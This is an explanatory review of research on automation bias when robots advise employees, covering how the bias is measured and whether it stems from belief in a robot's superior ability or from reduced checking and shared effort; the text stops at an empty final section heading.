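# Automation bias when robots advise employees: what strengthens it and what weakens it

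## What automation bias is and how it is measured when a robot gives advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice, or to do nothing because the system gives none, when available evidence shows that the system is wrong. Much of the early research took place in flight simulators, where pilots could see a computer's recommendation and their own instruments at the same time. Researchers have since looked for the bias among doctors, pathologists and other professionals who work with software. Robotic advisers are a further case. These are physical robots that recommend a decision but leave it to a person, so the term excludes the investment programs known as "robo-advisers", which have no body.

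Suppose a warehouse robot advises a supervisor to ship one pallet first, but the date on another pallet's label shows that the other pallet is more urgent. A supervisor who follows the robot anyway shows automation bias. If the label had fallen off, the same mistake would simply result from bad information, because she would have had nothing to check the advice against.

### The engine-fire study

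In the classic demonstration, *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared how flight crews in a simulated cockpit handled an engine shutdown with a paper checklist and with two kinds of electronic checklist. Mosier later described the dilemma from the pilot's point of view. The aircraft has probably taken in birds from the runway. Engine readings and vibration levels indicate that the left engine is recovering and the right one is getting worse. But the electronic aids display an instruction to shut down the "fire damaged" engine, which would leave the crew with one engine that barely works.

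*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that three quarters of the pilots with an automated checklist followed its faulty recommendation, compared with one quarter of those with a traditional checklist. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same split but refers to "crews" rather than pilots. Jovchevski and colleagues say the engine was not on fire, so the checklist was simply wrong. In Mosier's version, a fire warning conflicted with the gauges, and the gauges were the better guide. In both accounts, the instrument panel showed evidence against the advice.

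A quarter of the pilots using the paper checklist also shut down the wrong engine, so the automated checklist raised the error rate by 50 percentage points, from 25% to 75%. Mosier and colleagues attributed the difference to crews relying on the aircraft's state as the checklist displayed it and looking less at the aircraft's own systems. The researchers expected the same danger when crews carried out the steps from memory, which suggests that a well-practised human routine can also reduce checking.

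### Commission and omission errors

Shutting down the engine was a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot on autopilot who fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter reading clearly differs from the flight plan.

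People also miss events when they work without automation, so it is hard to attribute omission errors to automation without comparing aided people with a group doing the same task unaided. Skitka made this comparison in *Automation*, a report to NASA written in 1998 or later. Eighty undergraduates flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, reported their position at points on a map and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an on-screen monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka warned this half that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate.

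Across 100 events, the aid failed six times to alert students when it should have. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six events on average, and students without it missed 0.18. (In her discussion, Skitka reports accuracy on these events as 65% with the aid and 97% without. The second figure matches the averages, but the first is somewhat higher than they imply.) The aid also gave six directives that conflicted with the gauges or the map. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, and only one student followed none.

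Even so, the aided group did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events compared with 83.68 for the unaided group, because the aid was usually right and caught things that students missed on their own. A useful adviser can still cause automation bias, and a company that looks only at total performance may never notice it.

A robot's silence is harder to interpret than an instrument panel's. A pilot knows roughly which faults trigger an alarm, but an employee working beside a robot may not know what it is monitoring for. She can rely on its silence only if she believes it would have spoken had something been wrong.

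### Weak and strong bias

Jovchevski and colleagues' main distinction is between weak and strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, a person acts on the system's advice, or on the absence of any, without consulting readily accessible evidence to the contrary. In strong automation bias, the person has attended to that evidence and follows the system anyway. The error alone does not show which occurred, because a pilot who wrongly follows the computer may never have looked at the gauges, or may have read them and followed the computer anyway. "Weak" refers to how little thought goes into the decision, and weak bias can do as much damage as strong bias.

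Their example of the weak form is a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect advice from the software raised commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3% compared with prescribing without advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

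For the strong form, Jovchevski and colleagues cite Rosbach and colleagues (2025). Twenty-eight trained pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own assessment for a conflicting AI recommendation. The switch improved the estimate in 29 cases and overturned a correct judgement in 38. Jovchevski and colleagues treat those 38 cases, about 7% of all assisted estimates, as the rate of automation bias. This rate is not comparable with the 75% from the cockpit, because it is a share of all advice, right and wrong, while the cockpit figure is a share of the people who received wrong advice.

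Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether trust is well placed depends on how good the system is, regardless of the user's confidence. They are answering the objection that the pathologists may simply have been unsure of themselves, that deferring to a good system is sensible when one lacks confidence, and that hardly anyone follows a machine while confident that it is wrong. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy but is not sure. He knows that the scoring system learned from data with too few such applicants. If he defers to it because it has generally served him well, and the decision turns out wrong, his uncertainty does not excuse him, because he had a specific reason to doubt the system in this case.

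That reply is convincing for the loan officer, who knows about the gap in the data. It is less convincing for the pathologists, because nothing in the account of the experiment suggests that they knew when the AI was likely to fail. An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) provides better support, as it recorded how strongly people held their own view before they received any advice. Participants used another player's record to judge whether that player would cooperate in a two-player game. Among those who thought the other player "very likely" to opt out, 6% cooperated in the control group, and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect. So, at least in a game, people will override their own firm judgement to follow a machine's advice.

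Employers need different remedies for the two forms. A rule that makes the warehouse supervisor read the label should help if she never reads it, but it will change little if she already reads it and concludes that the robot must know something she doesn't.

Both forms require that the contrary evidence was available. Jovchevski and colleagues test this by asking whether someone with the expertise the role calls for could have recognised the contradiction with proper effort. Evidence in a database does not count if it would take an unreasonable amount of time to retrieve. A supervisor who has four seconds per pallet is overworked, and whoever set that pace is responsible for her mistakes.

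### Counting good and bad acceptances

Most studies measure how often people follow an adviser's recommendations. That measure combines sensible acceptances with mistaken ones, but two other rates separate them. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that they reject.

Take a robot that gives an employee 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 90 are right.

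| | Robot right | Robot wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee accepts | 85 | 7 | 92 |
| Employee rejects | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

She accepts 7 of the robot's 10 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 70%, and rejects 5 of its 90 correct ones, an under-reliance rate of 5.6%. Her overall agreement rate of 92% still looks appropriate for a robot that is right 90% of the time, because wrong advice is too rare for the seven bad acceptances to change it much.

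The robot may not have caused all seven mistakes. If, working alone, she would have judged 6 of the 10 cases where the robot was wrong correctly, she would have made four mistakes anyway, so the advice added three. The cockpit comparison works the same way, with the paper-checklist group as the baseline. An over-reliance rate without such a baseline overstates the machine's influence.

The other 90 cases also matter. If she would have got 70 of them right alone and the robot's advice helped her get another 15 right, her total rose from 76 to 88, even though she lost three decisions she would otherwise have made correctly. She still did slightly worse than the robot alone, which would have got 90 right. For routine decisions, a company might accept losing three correct decisions to gain 15, but it might not if those three errors injure somebody.

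Ten wrong recommendations are also very few to judge a person by. One more acceptance would raise the rate from 70% to 80%, and the 95% confidence interval for 7 acceptances out of 10 is about 35% to 93%. A more accurate robot makes fewer errors, so an employer has to wait longer for enough of them to measure the rate, which is why experimenters plant errors.

### The same gap in an experiment

In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 126 people in the United States, recruited online, who watched six ships on a simplified radar display. One ship was hostile and would either hunt or shadow the participant's own ship. To identify it, participants moved their ship up to 35 times per trial and watched which ships responded. About a quarter of all ship movements were random, so a few moves gave little evidence. From the sixth move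 on, an algorithm highlighted the most likely suspect in yellow. Participants therefore received advice from a coloured mark on a screen rather than from a robot.

The aid picked the right ship 87% of the time. Participants agreed with it on 87% of all trials and on 71% of the trials where it was wrong, so over-reliance was 71%. These figures imply that they accepted roughly 89% of its correct recommendations, so under-reliance was about 11%. With the aid, they identified both the ship and its behaviour on 75% of trials, which was much better than their unaided performance but well below the aid's own 87%.

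Patton and colleagues concluded that participants did not simply agree blindly, because 71% is significantly lower than the aid's reliability. The conclusion seems right, although stronger evidence for it is that participants followed bad advice less often than good advice (71% versus 89%). Patton and colleagues also note that Strickland and colleagues, who fitted formal models to a similar task, found a mixture of blind adherence and deliberate contradiction.

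The 71% is best read as an upper limit on automation bias, because some participants who agreed with the algorithm when it was wrong may have made the same mistake without its advice. The algorithm drew its conclusions from the participant's own manoeuvres. If a participant happened to sail in the same direction as a harmless patrol ship, the algorithm could wrongly identify the patrol ship as a shadower, and the participant could easily do the same unprompted.

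### Advice on quantities

Many workplace recommendations are estimates, such as how long a repair will take or how much stock to order, and people can go part of the way towards an estimate. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an employee first estimates that a repair will take 10 hours, the robot estimates 20, and she settles on 16. Her weight of advice is (16 − 10) / (20 − 10), or 0.6. A value of 0 means she kept her first estimate, and 1 means she adopted the robot's. The value is below 0 if she moves away from the advice and above 1 if she overshoots it. If the robot's estimate equals her first one, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined, so researchers have to drop such cases.

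The formula does not include the true answer. If the repair takes 18 hours, the robot's advice reduced her error from 8 hours to 2, but if it takes 12, the same weight of 0.6 increased her error from 2 hours to 4. We therefore can't tell whether a high weight of advice reflects automation bias without knowing how good the advice was and what she could have known about it. The measure also requires a first estimate, which makes the employee think before the robot gives its advice. In ordinary work she might skip that step, so such an experiment could understate how much she relies on the robot.

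All of these measures record what people do. Questionnaires are cheaper but can mislead. Aviation Today describes a trial in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false message from the cockpit alerting system, then stated on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The students in Skitka's study thought about 82% of the aid's directives were correct, when 94% were, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. In the ship experiment, half the participants also received a sentence explaining why the aid had singled out a ship. They reported more trust in the aid than the others did (5.49 against 5.03 on a seven-point scale), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they agreed with it when it was wrong (74% against 68%).

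Calibration is how closely people's reliance on an adviser matches how often the adviser is right. Given results like these, researchers have to assess calibration from people's decisions and treat stated trust as a supplement at most.

### Antecedents, moderators and mediators

Conditions might strengthen or weaken automation bias in three ways. An antecedent itself raises or lowers the bias. A moderator changes how strongly another factor affects it. A mediator is a step through which one factor affects another.

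A regression makes the difference between the first two visible. Suppose an experimenter gives some employees advice from a robot and others the same advice on a screen, and records whether each employee is experienced in the task:

over-reliance = b₀ + b₁ × robot + b₂ × experience + b₃ × (robot × experience) + error

"Robot" is 1 for a robot and 0 for a screen, and "experience" is 1 for experienced staff and 0 for beginners. The last product is the interaction term. With invented values of b₀ = 0.40, b₁ = 0.20, b₂ = −0.10 and b₃ = −0.15, beginners accept 40% of wrong advice from the screen and 60% from the robot. Experienced staff accept 30% from the screen and 35% from the robot. The robot therefore adds 20 points for beginners and 5 for experienced staff. The difference between those two effects is b₃. Experience is a moderator because b₃ is not zero, and it is also an antecedent because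 experienced staff accept less wrong advice even from a screen.

If the experimenter had left out the interaction term, the analysis would have produced one average effect of the robot, which would be wrong for both groups. Detecting an interaction usually takes many more participants than detecting a simple difference, so a small study that finds no moderation has not ruled it out.

Testing for a mediator, a factor through which the robot affects over-reliance, requires a different analysis. For example, a robot's physical presence (its embodiment) may make employees think it is more competent, and this belief may make them accept its advice. The experimenter estimates how much the robot raises perceived competence, and how much perceived competence raises over-reliance among people with the same kind of adviser. In a simple linear model, the product of these estimates is the part of the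 robot's effect on over-reliance that occurs through perceived competence. The second estimate is less reliable because experimenters can randomly assign employees a robot or a screen but not a belief about its competence. Employees who rate the robot highly may differ in other ways that also make them compliant.

Authors do not always distinguish mediators from moderators. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, summarise earlier reviews as having found "mediators" in user factors, task characteristics and environmental conditions, but then describe experience, a user factor, as a moderator. Jovchevski and colleagues likewise write that workload and accountability mediate the bias, where "influence" would be the safer word. The comparison that the researchers ran establishes a factor's role, and the label in the text is a poor guide to it.

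### Using a robot and over-relying on it

Adoption is a company's or an employee's decision to use an adviser at all. Over-reliance can only arise afterwards, when someone accepts advice they should have rejected. An employee who consults the robot fifty times a day may still have a very low over-reliance rate, and one who switches it off has no rate at all because she has no recommendations to accept.

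A condition that raises adoption may therefore have no effect on over-reliance, or may reduce it if regular users learn where the robot fails. Also, if the employees who most distrust machines never consult the robot, the over-reliance rate among those who do will not predict the rate once management makes consulting it compulsory. Romeo and Conti separated adoption from over-reliance when choosing studies to review, excluding those on whether people accept or trust AI unless they also dealt with automation bias.

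Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when the machine would have done better than one's own judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues treat it as the opposite failing to automation bias. The same workforce can show both. In the ship experiment, participants rejected about a tenth of the good recommendations and accepted most of the bad ones.

The recent literature on automation bias contains little evidence on how widely companies have adopted robotic advisers. In the opening of their 2026 paper, Jovchevski and colleagues list diagnostic algorithms, flight-deck automation, AI assistants that summarise intelligence reports, and chatbots as present-day advisers, but no robots. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants. Their search terms covered professionals, over-reliance and collaboration between people and AI,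 but did not include the word "robot". Neither paper counts robots in companies, so neither shows whether robotic advisers are in regular use, in a few pilot projects or almost nowhere. The studies of pilots, students, pathologists and ship-watchers all concern advice from software, and experiments with robots are needed to establish whether their results carry over to a machine with a body.

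## The view that employees defer because the robot seems more able

Stock-Homburg and Nguyen, two researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, think people comply with a faulty robot because they believe it is better at the task than they are. Their 2023 paper, *See No Evil, Hear No Evil*, reports two experiments on automation bias in a corporate setting, using social robots (robots built to talk and interact with people) and 648 participants in all. Nguyen's 2025 dissertation, *When Robots Err*, appears to describe the same two experiments and explains the theory behind them more fully.

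### From comparison to compliance

Nguyen argues that when a robot recommends something, employees implicitly compare their own ability with the robot's. They judge the robot more able, so they defer to its recommendation even though the robot is faulty. Nguyen bases this on what she calls the "Automation Authority and Superiority Theory". She also draws on diffusion of responsibility, the idea that people feel less answerable for a task when someone else shares it.

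The comparison may be perfectly sensible. Suppose the warehouse supervisor believes that the robot picks the more urgent of two pallets with probability r, and that she does so with probability s. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that the robot is the one who is right is

r(1 − s) / [r(1 − s) + s(1 − r)]

This probability is above one half whenever r is greater than s. With r = 0.9 and s = 0.7 it is 0.79, so she should follow the robot if she knows nothing else about the pallets. Once she reads the dates on the labels, her own chance of being right about these two pallets rises to, say, 0.98, and the probability that the robot is right falls to 0.16. Supervisors don't do this calculation at work, but it illustrates the mistake according to the ability view, which is that she still puts her chance of being right at 0.7 after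 reading the labels has raised it to 0.98.

The view therefore fits strong automation bias better than the weak form, in which the person never looks at the contrary evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two reasons why users follow incorrect advice: they overlook signs of an error, or they see the system as superior to their own judgement. The second reason does not fit the students in Skitka's flight simulation. They followed most of the aid's wrong directives, although they had little reason to feel inferior to it at a task as simple as reading a gauge.

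*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on the ethics of social robots, suggests one reason a robot might benefit from the comparison more than other software does. It argues that people regard algorithmic decisions as less biased than human ones, and therefore more reliable, and that a social robot is also a companion in the conversation. The combination of "social peer and calculating computer" would then give the robot unusual authority. This argument about how people see robots needs experiments to support it.

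One step in this view has experimental support. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (2021), participants watched videos of a robot playing against a human in a shell game, where a player has to keep track of a hidden object. Those who saw a competent robot expected to trust it more and considered it more trustworthy, and their perception of its competence accounted for part of the difference. So a robot's performance does affect how able people think it is, and that belief goes with trust. But the participants only gave ratings, with no decision to make and no chance to follow bad advice. The experimenters also did not vary how able participants thought they themselves were.

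That last omission matters because the ability view concerns how employees judge the robot's ability compared with their own. If it is correct, an employer could reduce automation bias without changing the robot, by showing employees the kinds of case in which they outperform it. This would not follow if deference depended only on how impressive the robot looks.

### The two Darmstadt experiments

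Nguyen ran the first experiment as a laboratory study inside a company and the second online. Stock-Homburg and Nguyen list the sample sizes as 210 and 438, presumably in the same order.

In the company study, users showed automation bias "in their perception and behavior" when dealing with a faulty robot. Perceptual bias presumably means that they judged the robot or its advice too favourably, and behavioural bias that they acted on the advice. The distinction helps test the theory, because someone who complies with a robot while privately thinking it wrong would show only behavioural bias. The claim about the implicit comparison also comes from this study. Nguyen reports that users implicitly compared themselves unfavourably with the robot, so they deferred to it and complied.

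In the online study, participants overrated the robot, and their automation bias was strong enough to make their decisions worse.

The abstracts of the paper and the dissertation give the direction of most of the effects but no effect sizes, so a reader cannot tell whether the robot changed one decision in twenty or one in two. They also do not specify the robot, the tasks, the robot's error, the comparison condition or the scales for perceptual and behavioural bias.

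The comparison condition is the most important of these details. Without it, a reader cannot tell how many of the wrong answers people would have given alone, or accepted just as readily from a screen or a colleague. The evidence that people compared their own ability with the robot's is also uncertain. If participants rated the robot and themselves after they had complied, they may have raised their opinion of the robot to justify complying.

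### What strengthened and weakened the bias

Stock-Homburg and Nguyen found that the robot's competence increased automation bias, and that the size of the increase depended on the complexity of the task. On the ability view, a competent-seeming robot should have the most influence when the task is complex, because complexity makes employees doubt themselves, and little when they can see the answer for themselves. The abstracts don't give the direction of the interaction, so the result is compatible with this view but doesn't confirm it.

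In the dissertation, Nguyen specifies that the interaction involves perceived competence. This is the right variable for the theory, since an employee can only compare herself with the robot as she sees it. But perceived competence is harder to interpret than a difference the experimenters created, because people who perceive the same robot as more competent may be more trusting in general or less skilled at the task.

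The bias was stronger for emotional tasks than for analytical ones. The ability view has difficulty explaining this, because people would presumably feel more inferior to a machine at calculation than at understanding feelings. The result may depend on how people rate themselves as well as how they rate the robot. An employee can often check an analytical answer, for example by adding up the figures again, but she may have no way to confirm her judgment of how a colleague will take bad news. If that uncertainty lowers her confidence enough, she could defer to a robot even if she doesn't consider it especially good with emotions. Other studies of emotional and analytical tasks are needed to show whether the pattern is general.

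A more reliable robot weakened automation bias in the online study, which is a more direct problem for this view. Stock-Homburg and Nguyen call the result surprising. Under the formula above, people should defer more to a more reliable robot because its r is higher. Perhaps competence and reliability affect people differently. A robot can seem highly capable because of how it speaks and what it claims to know, and still make frequent mistakes. Reliability only becomes apparent over a series of recommendations, and an employee who follows them closely enough to notice it may also notice an occasional one that does not fit. This explanation is a guess, and researchers disagree more generally about whether a dependable adviser makes people check less.

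In both studies, automation bias also lowered satisfaction with the robot, but only through an intermediate step, with no separate direct effect (an indirect-only mediation). The abstracts do not name the step. Poorer decisions are an obvious candidate, since someone who has made a mistake by following a robot's advice has a reason to be dissatisfied with it. If so, a company should not take high satisfaction among new users as evidence that they are using the robot well. Stock-Homburg and Nguyen conclude that employers should prevent staff from treating a robot meant to support their decisions as a system that can work by itself.

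### False news from a robot

Nguyen ran two further experiments, one online and one in a laboratory, on whether people believe false news when a robot tells it. She used signal detection theory to measure separately how well people distinguish true stories from false ones (sensitivity) and how readily they accept any story (response bias). People who heard false news from a robot accepted it more readily and were worse at identifying it than people who heard it from a human. Their lower sensitivity in turn made them spread more false news.

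The drop in sensitivity suggests that the robot affected how listeners judged the stories, and that they were not merely humouring it. A listener who only wanted to be agreeable would accept more stories of both kinds, which would change her response bias, but she would have no reason to become worse at telling the two kinds apart. The drop does not show that listeners thought the robot cleverer than themselves, because they might equally have found it distracting or left the checking to it.

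*Artificial Intelligence in Broadcasting* reports a compatible result from a small independent experiment, in which a social robot without a human shape told 40 people in Brazil three news stories, one of them fabricated. The participants found the robot highly credible, and those who trusted it more were more willing to accept robots in journalism, but its credibility did not help them detect the fabrication.

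### A robot that contradicts a person's memory

*Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025), a study of a healthcare robot, gives details that the Darmstadt abstracts lack. Each of 176 people recruited online (average age 41) watched one of four videos filmed from the user's point of view. In every video, a Furhat, a talking robot head, is a family's health assistant. The user comes home from a mindfulness session and asks the robot to record it. The robot does so, then says that it is 4 PM and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers the time as 5 PM.

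Participants imagined themselves as the user and said when they would take the medication. Most (113) chose the robot's time, while 53 kept to the remembered time. Nine gave some other answer, and one would not have taken the medication. Among the 166 who chose one of the two times, 68% followed the robot, significantly more than half.

Wang and colleagues then asked for the most likely reason for the discrepancy. The answers went with very different choices:

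| Most likely reason, according to the participant | Participants | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The user had made a mistake | 63 | 55 (87%) |
| The robot was faulty or had wrong information or settings | 35 | 16 (46%) |
| Someone else had changed the information | 35 | 12 (34%) |
| The clocks had changed | 16 | 10 (63%) |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that many people followed the robot even though they suspected a malfunction or interference by another person, and they regard this as a sign of overtrust. Those participants had a specific reason to doubt the advice, but only 28 of the 70 who blamed the robot or a third party (40%) followed it, compared with 87% of those who blamed the user. The ability view would predict this difference, because those who blamed the user considered the human the weaker source.

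Participants chose a time before explaining the discrepancy, which weakens that evidence. Someone who had picked 4 PM might have decided afterwards that the user must have misremembered, because that explanation justified the choice.

In half of the videos, the robot only stated the time. In the other half, it answered the user's doubts with an explanation and system records, which mentioned an iPad and the family's shared account. Only 22% of the people who saw the robot explain itself blamed the user, compared with 50% of those who saw it only state the time. If blaming the user leads people to comply, the robot's explanation should also have reduced compliance. Taking the study's counts at face value, compliance was 36 percentage points higher among people who blamed the user than among those who didn't. The 28-point drop in blame should then reduce compliance by about 10 points, and compliance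 did fall by 10 points, from 69% to 59%.

That agreement looks clearer than the data justify. Wang and colleagues found that the explanation had no statistically significant effect on people's decisions, but a study of this size would detect a true difference of 10 points only about three times in ten. The results are consistent with blame as a mediator, which a larger experiment could test.

It is doubtful that any of this was automation bias in the strict sense. The video did not establish which time was correct, so nobody can count the wrong recommendations that participants accepted. The user's memory was also much weaker evidence than a label or a cockpit gauge, and some participants may have thought that an hour made no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants may also have accepted the instruction because that was easier than questioning it. They tested only one model,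 and they acknowledge that people might react differently to a robot in the room. An employee has more at stake than somebody choosing for a fictional user, but may also know the task far better than a patient knows a medication schedule.

### Belief, politeness or the demands of the experiment

People will do as a robot asks without judging whether it is right. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021), a robot coach asked participants to keep practising a task after they had said they wanted to stop. Most continued and worked diligently, although a human coach obtained more compliance than any of the robots. SWPS University in Poland reports a similar gap in its own research, with 63% obedience to humanoid robots in positions of authority and 75% to people. In both cases the participants were responding to an instruction, so a comparison of abilities would have been irrelevant.

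The participants in the first Darmstadt study may have felt the same pressure. The experiment took place inside a company, so they could reasonably have assumed that somebody wanted them to use the robot. Some of the behavioural bias in that study may therefore have been cooperation with the researchers or the firm.

Obedience is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If it were, humans should influence people at least as much as machines do, but in Klingbeil and colleagues' cooperation game, the supposed AI had a significant influence and the human expert did not. Something about the machine as a source of answers seems to matter, plausibly its presumed ability.

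*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a set of experiments with assistants based on large language models, reports a result that the ability view has difficulty explaining. After receiving feedback on their answers, participants in one experiment rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 on a seven-point reliability scale, but they still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. This result is an exception, since participants generally relied more on advisers they rated higher, and the adviser was software with no body. Even so, a low opinion of an adviser evidently does not guarantee that people will reject its advice.

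Someone who holds the ability view could answthat deference depends on how able the assistant seems relative to the participant. If the questions were difficult, a participant might have thought that the assistant was poor but that she was worse. To test this, the experimenters would need participants to rate their own reliability on the same scale for each question.

Attention from a robot can also make up for its lack of ability. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) reports an experiment that varied whether a robot was competent and whether it was attentive, then measured how often people followed its inaccurate recommendations in a cognitive task. Its statistics suggest there were 80 participants. An incompetent robot that had paid attention to participants misled them about as often as a competent one, and more often than an incompetent robot that had not. Competence had no significant effect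 when averaged over both levels of attentiveness. The difference between the two incompetent robots only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, employees could show as much automation bias with an attentive but mediocre robot as with a highly capable one.

In the healthcare study, 70% of participants followed an attentive version of the robot, which greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations and showed empathy, and 58% followed a curt version. The difference was not statistically significant. Politeness is unlikely to explain why 58% followed the curt version, because participants were watching a recording and had nobody to offend.

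Face-to-face evidence also counts against the politeness explanation, at least when the answer is obvious. Tony Belpaeme, who helped run an experiment in which robots gave wrong answers to children and adults, told Digital Trends that the children went along with the errors but the adults did not. An adult would give the robot "a puzzled look" and then answer correctly, which suggests that the adults were not especially afraid of hurting its feelings. The ability view easily explains their behaviour, since they could see the right answer and had no reason to feel less able than the robot.

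*The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* (2021) describes a more subtle test, in which participants made perceptual estimates alongside a robot. In one condition, the robot relied heavily on the participant's estimates in its final decisions. Rather than reciprocate, participants seem to have taken the robot's deference as a sign of uncertainty or incompetence, and they lost confidence in its help. Their own performance also worsened. The researchers inferred the loss of confidence partly from that pattern, but the result is difficult to reconcile with a general wish to be nice to robots.

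High-school students behaved differently from Belpaeme's adults when the answers were less obvious. In *Sense and Sensibility* (2025), students answered true-or-false questions, heard a robot's answer and could then change their own. They disagreed with the robot 139 times and switched to its answer 117 times, including 34 times when it was wrong. They were more inclined to follow it when it seemed certain, which fits the idea that they were judging how much it knew. But the researchers mention the experimental setting, the robot's social presence and the true-or-false format as possible reasons for the students' uncertainty, and any of these could have led students to comply at times without believing the robot was more able.

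Belief in the robot's ability is therefore the most convincing explanation when a task is hard enough for people to doubt themselves, and a poor one when they can quickly check the answer. A better experiment would let employees give their answers privately, after the robot has left the room, and pay them for being right. Politeness would then have little effect, and employees could still defer to please the experimenter but would lose money when the robot was wrong. If the experimenters also told a random half of the employees, truthfully, how often they had beaten the robot on similar cases, a fall in over-reliance in that half would be good evidence that people make the comparison Nguyen describes.

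## The view that employees check less because the robot shares the work

The warehouse supervisor may think she reads labels at least as well as the robot and still ship the wrong pallet, because she no longer reads them carefully. She may be giving her attention to other work that seems to need it more, or she may be putting less effort into a job the robot is also doing. Neither explanation requires her to believe that the robot is better than she is. Both are about how well she checks, so they mainly concern weak automation bias.

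### Attention that goes elsewhere

The psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey set out the attention explanation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They reviewed research on automation bias together with older research on complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, and concluded that attention underlies both.

Their model starts with a person's readiness to leave a system unwatched, which depends on her attitude to technology and on how reliable and consistent the system is. This readiness does little harm while she has only one other task, because she can still watch the system. When more tasks compete for her attention, she takes it away from the automated task, which seems to run well without her. She then either stops checking the evidence or looks at it without taking it in.

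Skipping a check usually causes no problem, which strengthens the habit. If the robot is right about 95% of pallets and the supervisor skips the label on 20 of them, there is a 36% chance that all 20 are correct. Even if one is wrong, the customer's complaint may arrive weeks later. Noticing a failure should make her more careful again, but she notices fewer failures when she checks less.

Some evidence suggests that workload plays a role. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) cites a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which people caught fewer of an automated system's errors when they had several tasks than when they had one. The tracking task in Skitka's flight simulation may also be why her students missed so much, but every student had it, so we cannot tell from her results how much it contributed.

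People can also look at the right information and miss what it means. In a 2012 experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, participants opened the information they needed to detect an assistance system's error but missed the error, and afterwards did not know what the information had been. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) found that most of the pilots they observed scanned the display of the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. A company that makes staff open a record before they accept a robot's advice could therefore log every check as completed even if staff missed the robot's errors.

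A robot may not free any attention. *Can humanoid robots be used as a cognitive offloading tool?*, a review of experiments, concludes that sharing a task with a humanoid robot to reach a common goal adds to mental load and reduces performance. If so, the robot takes up some of the supervisor's attention, and she could neglect the labels without having decided to leave them to the robot.

### Effort that falls when work is shared

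Social loafing is putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. In classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope in a group than alone. Poor coordination explains some of the lost output, but people also try less.

Employees have less reason to try when nobody can tell who contributed what, because they can't be praised or blamed for their own part. They have even less reason when the contributions overlap. Suppose a batch of 80 circuit boards contains 24 defects. An inspector working alone who catches 90% of defects finds about 22. If a robot has already marked 95% of the 24, roughly one is left for her to find, and the search takes as long as before.

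Sharing the work matters even if the inspector doesn't think the robot is better than she is. A robot that catches only 70% of defects is a worse inspector than she is, but it reduces the number of defects her search adds from 22 to six or seven. The ability view gives no obvious reason to expect her to relax in this case.

Companies often have work checked twice for safety, but loafing reduces the benefit. Cymek gives the example of two independent inspectors who each detect 70% of faulty components and together detect 91%. If the second inspector relaxes and detects only 50%, the pair detects 85%, which is still much better than one inspector but worse than the company expects.

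People may also feel less responsible for a task they share, an effect called diffusion of responsibility, which Nguyen draws on. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* cites experiments in which the presence of another person or a robot weakened people's sense of agency, the feeling that their own actions bring about an outcome. In *Losing Control in Social Situations*, participants in a game felt less agency when another player was present, however many points they lost. The researchers took this as evidence that participants were not strategically blaming the other player for bad results. *Social Agency as a continuum* suggests that a weaker sense of agency may also underlie social loafing.

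Some recent experiments provide evidence against this view. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, by Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), 1,801 people in four studies read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake with loans. In one study, participants imagined that they were on the team and that its decisions had been discriminatory. They rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100 with an AI partner and 41 with a human one. Across the four studies, participants assigned the human team member 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to a belief that AI has less autonomy than a person because it works within limits that people set.

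If the same is true of robots, an employee might feel more responsible when working with a robot than with a colleague. But these participants were judging an imagined mistake after the fact and had no actual task to neglect. They also did not rate how responsible they would feel working alone, so the results do not show whether people feel less responsible with an AI partner than with no partner.

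Someone who feels responsible may still find it easier to leave work to a machine than to a person. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) argues that delegating to AI has fewer social drawbacks, because there is no relationship or standing to protect. If the supervisor left all the checking to a colleague, he might resent it when he found out, but she doesn't have to worry about that with the robot.

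### Checking circuit boards after a robot

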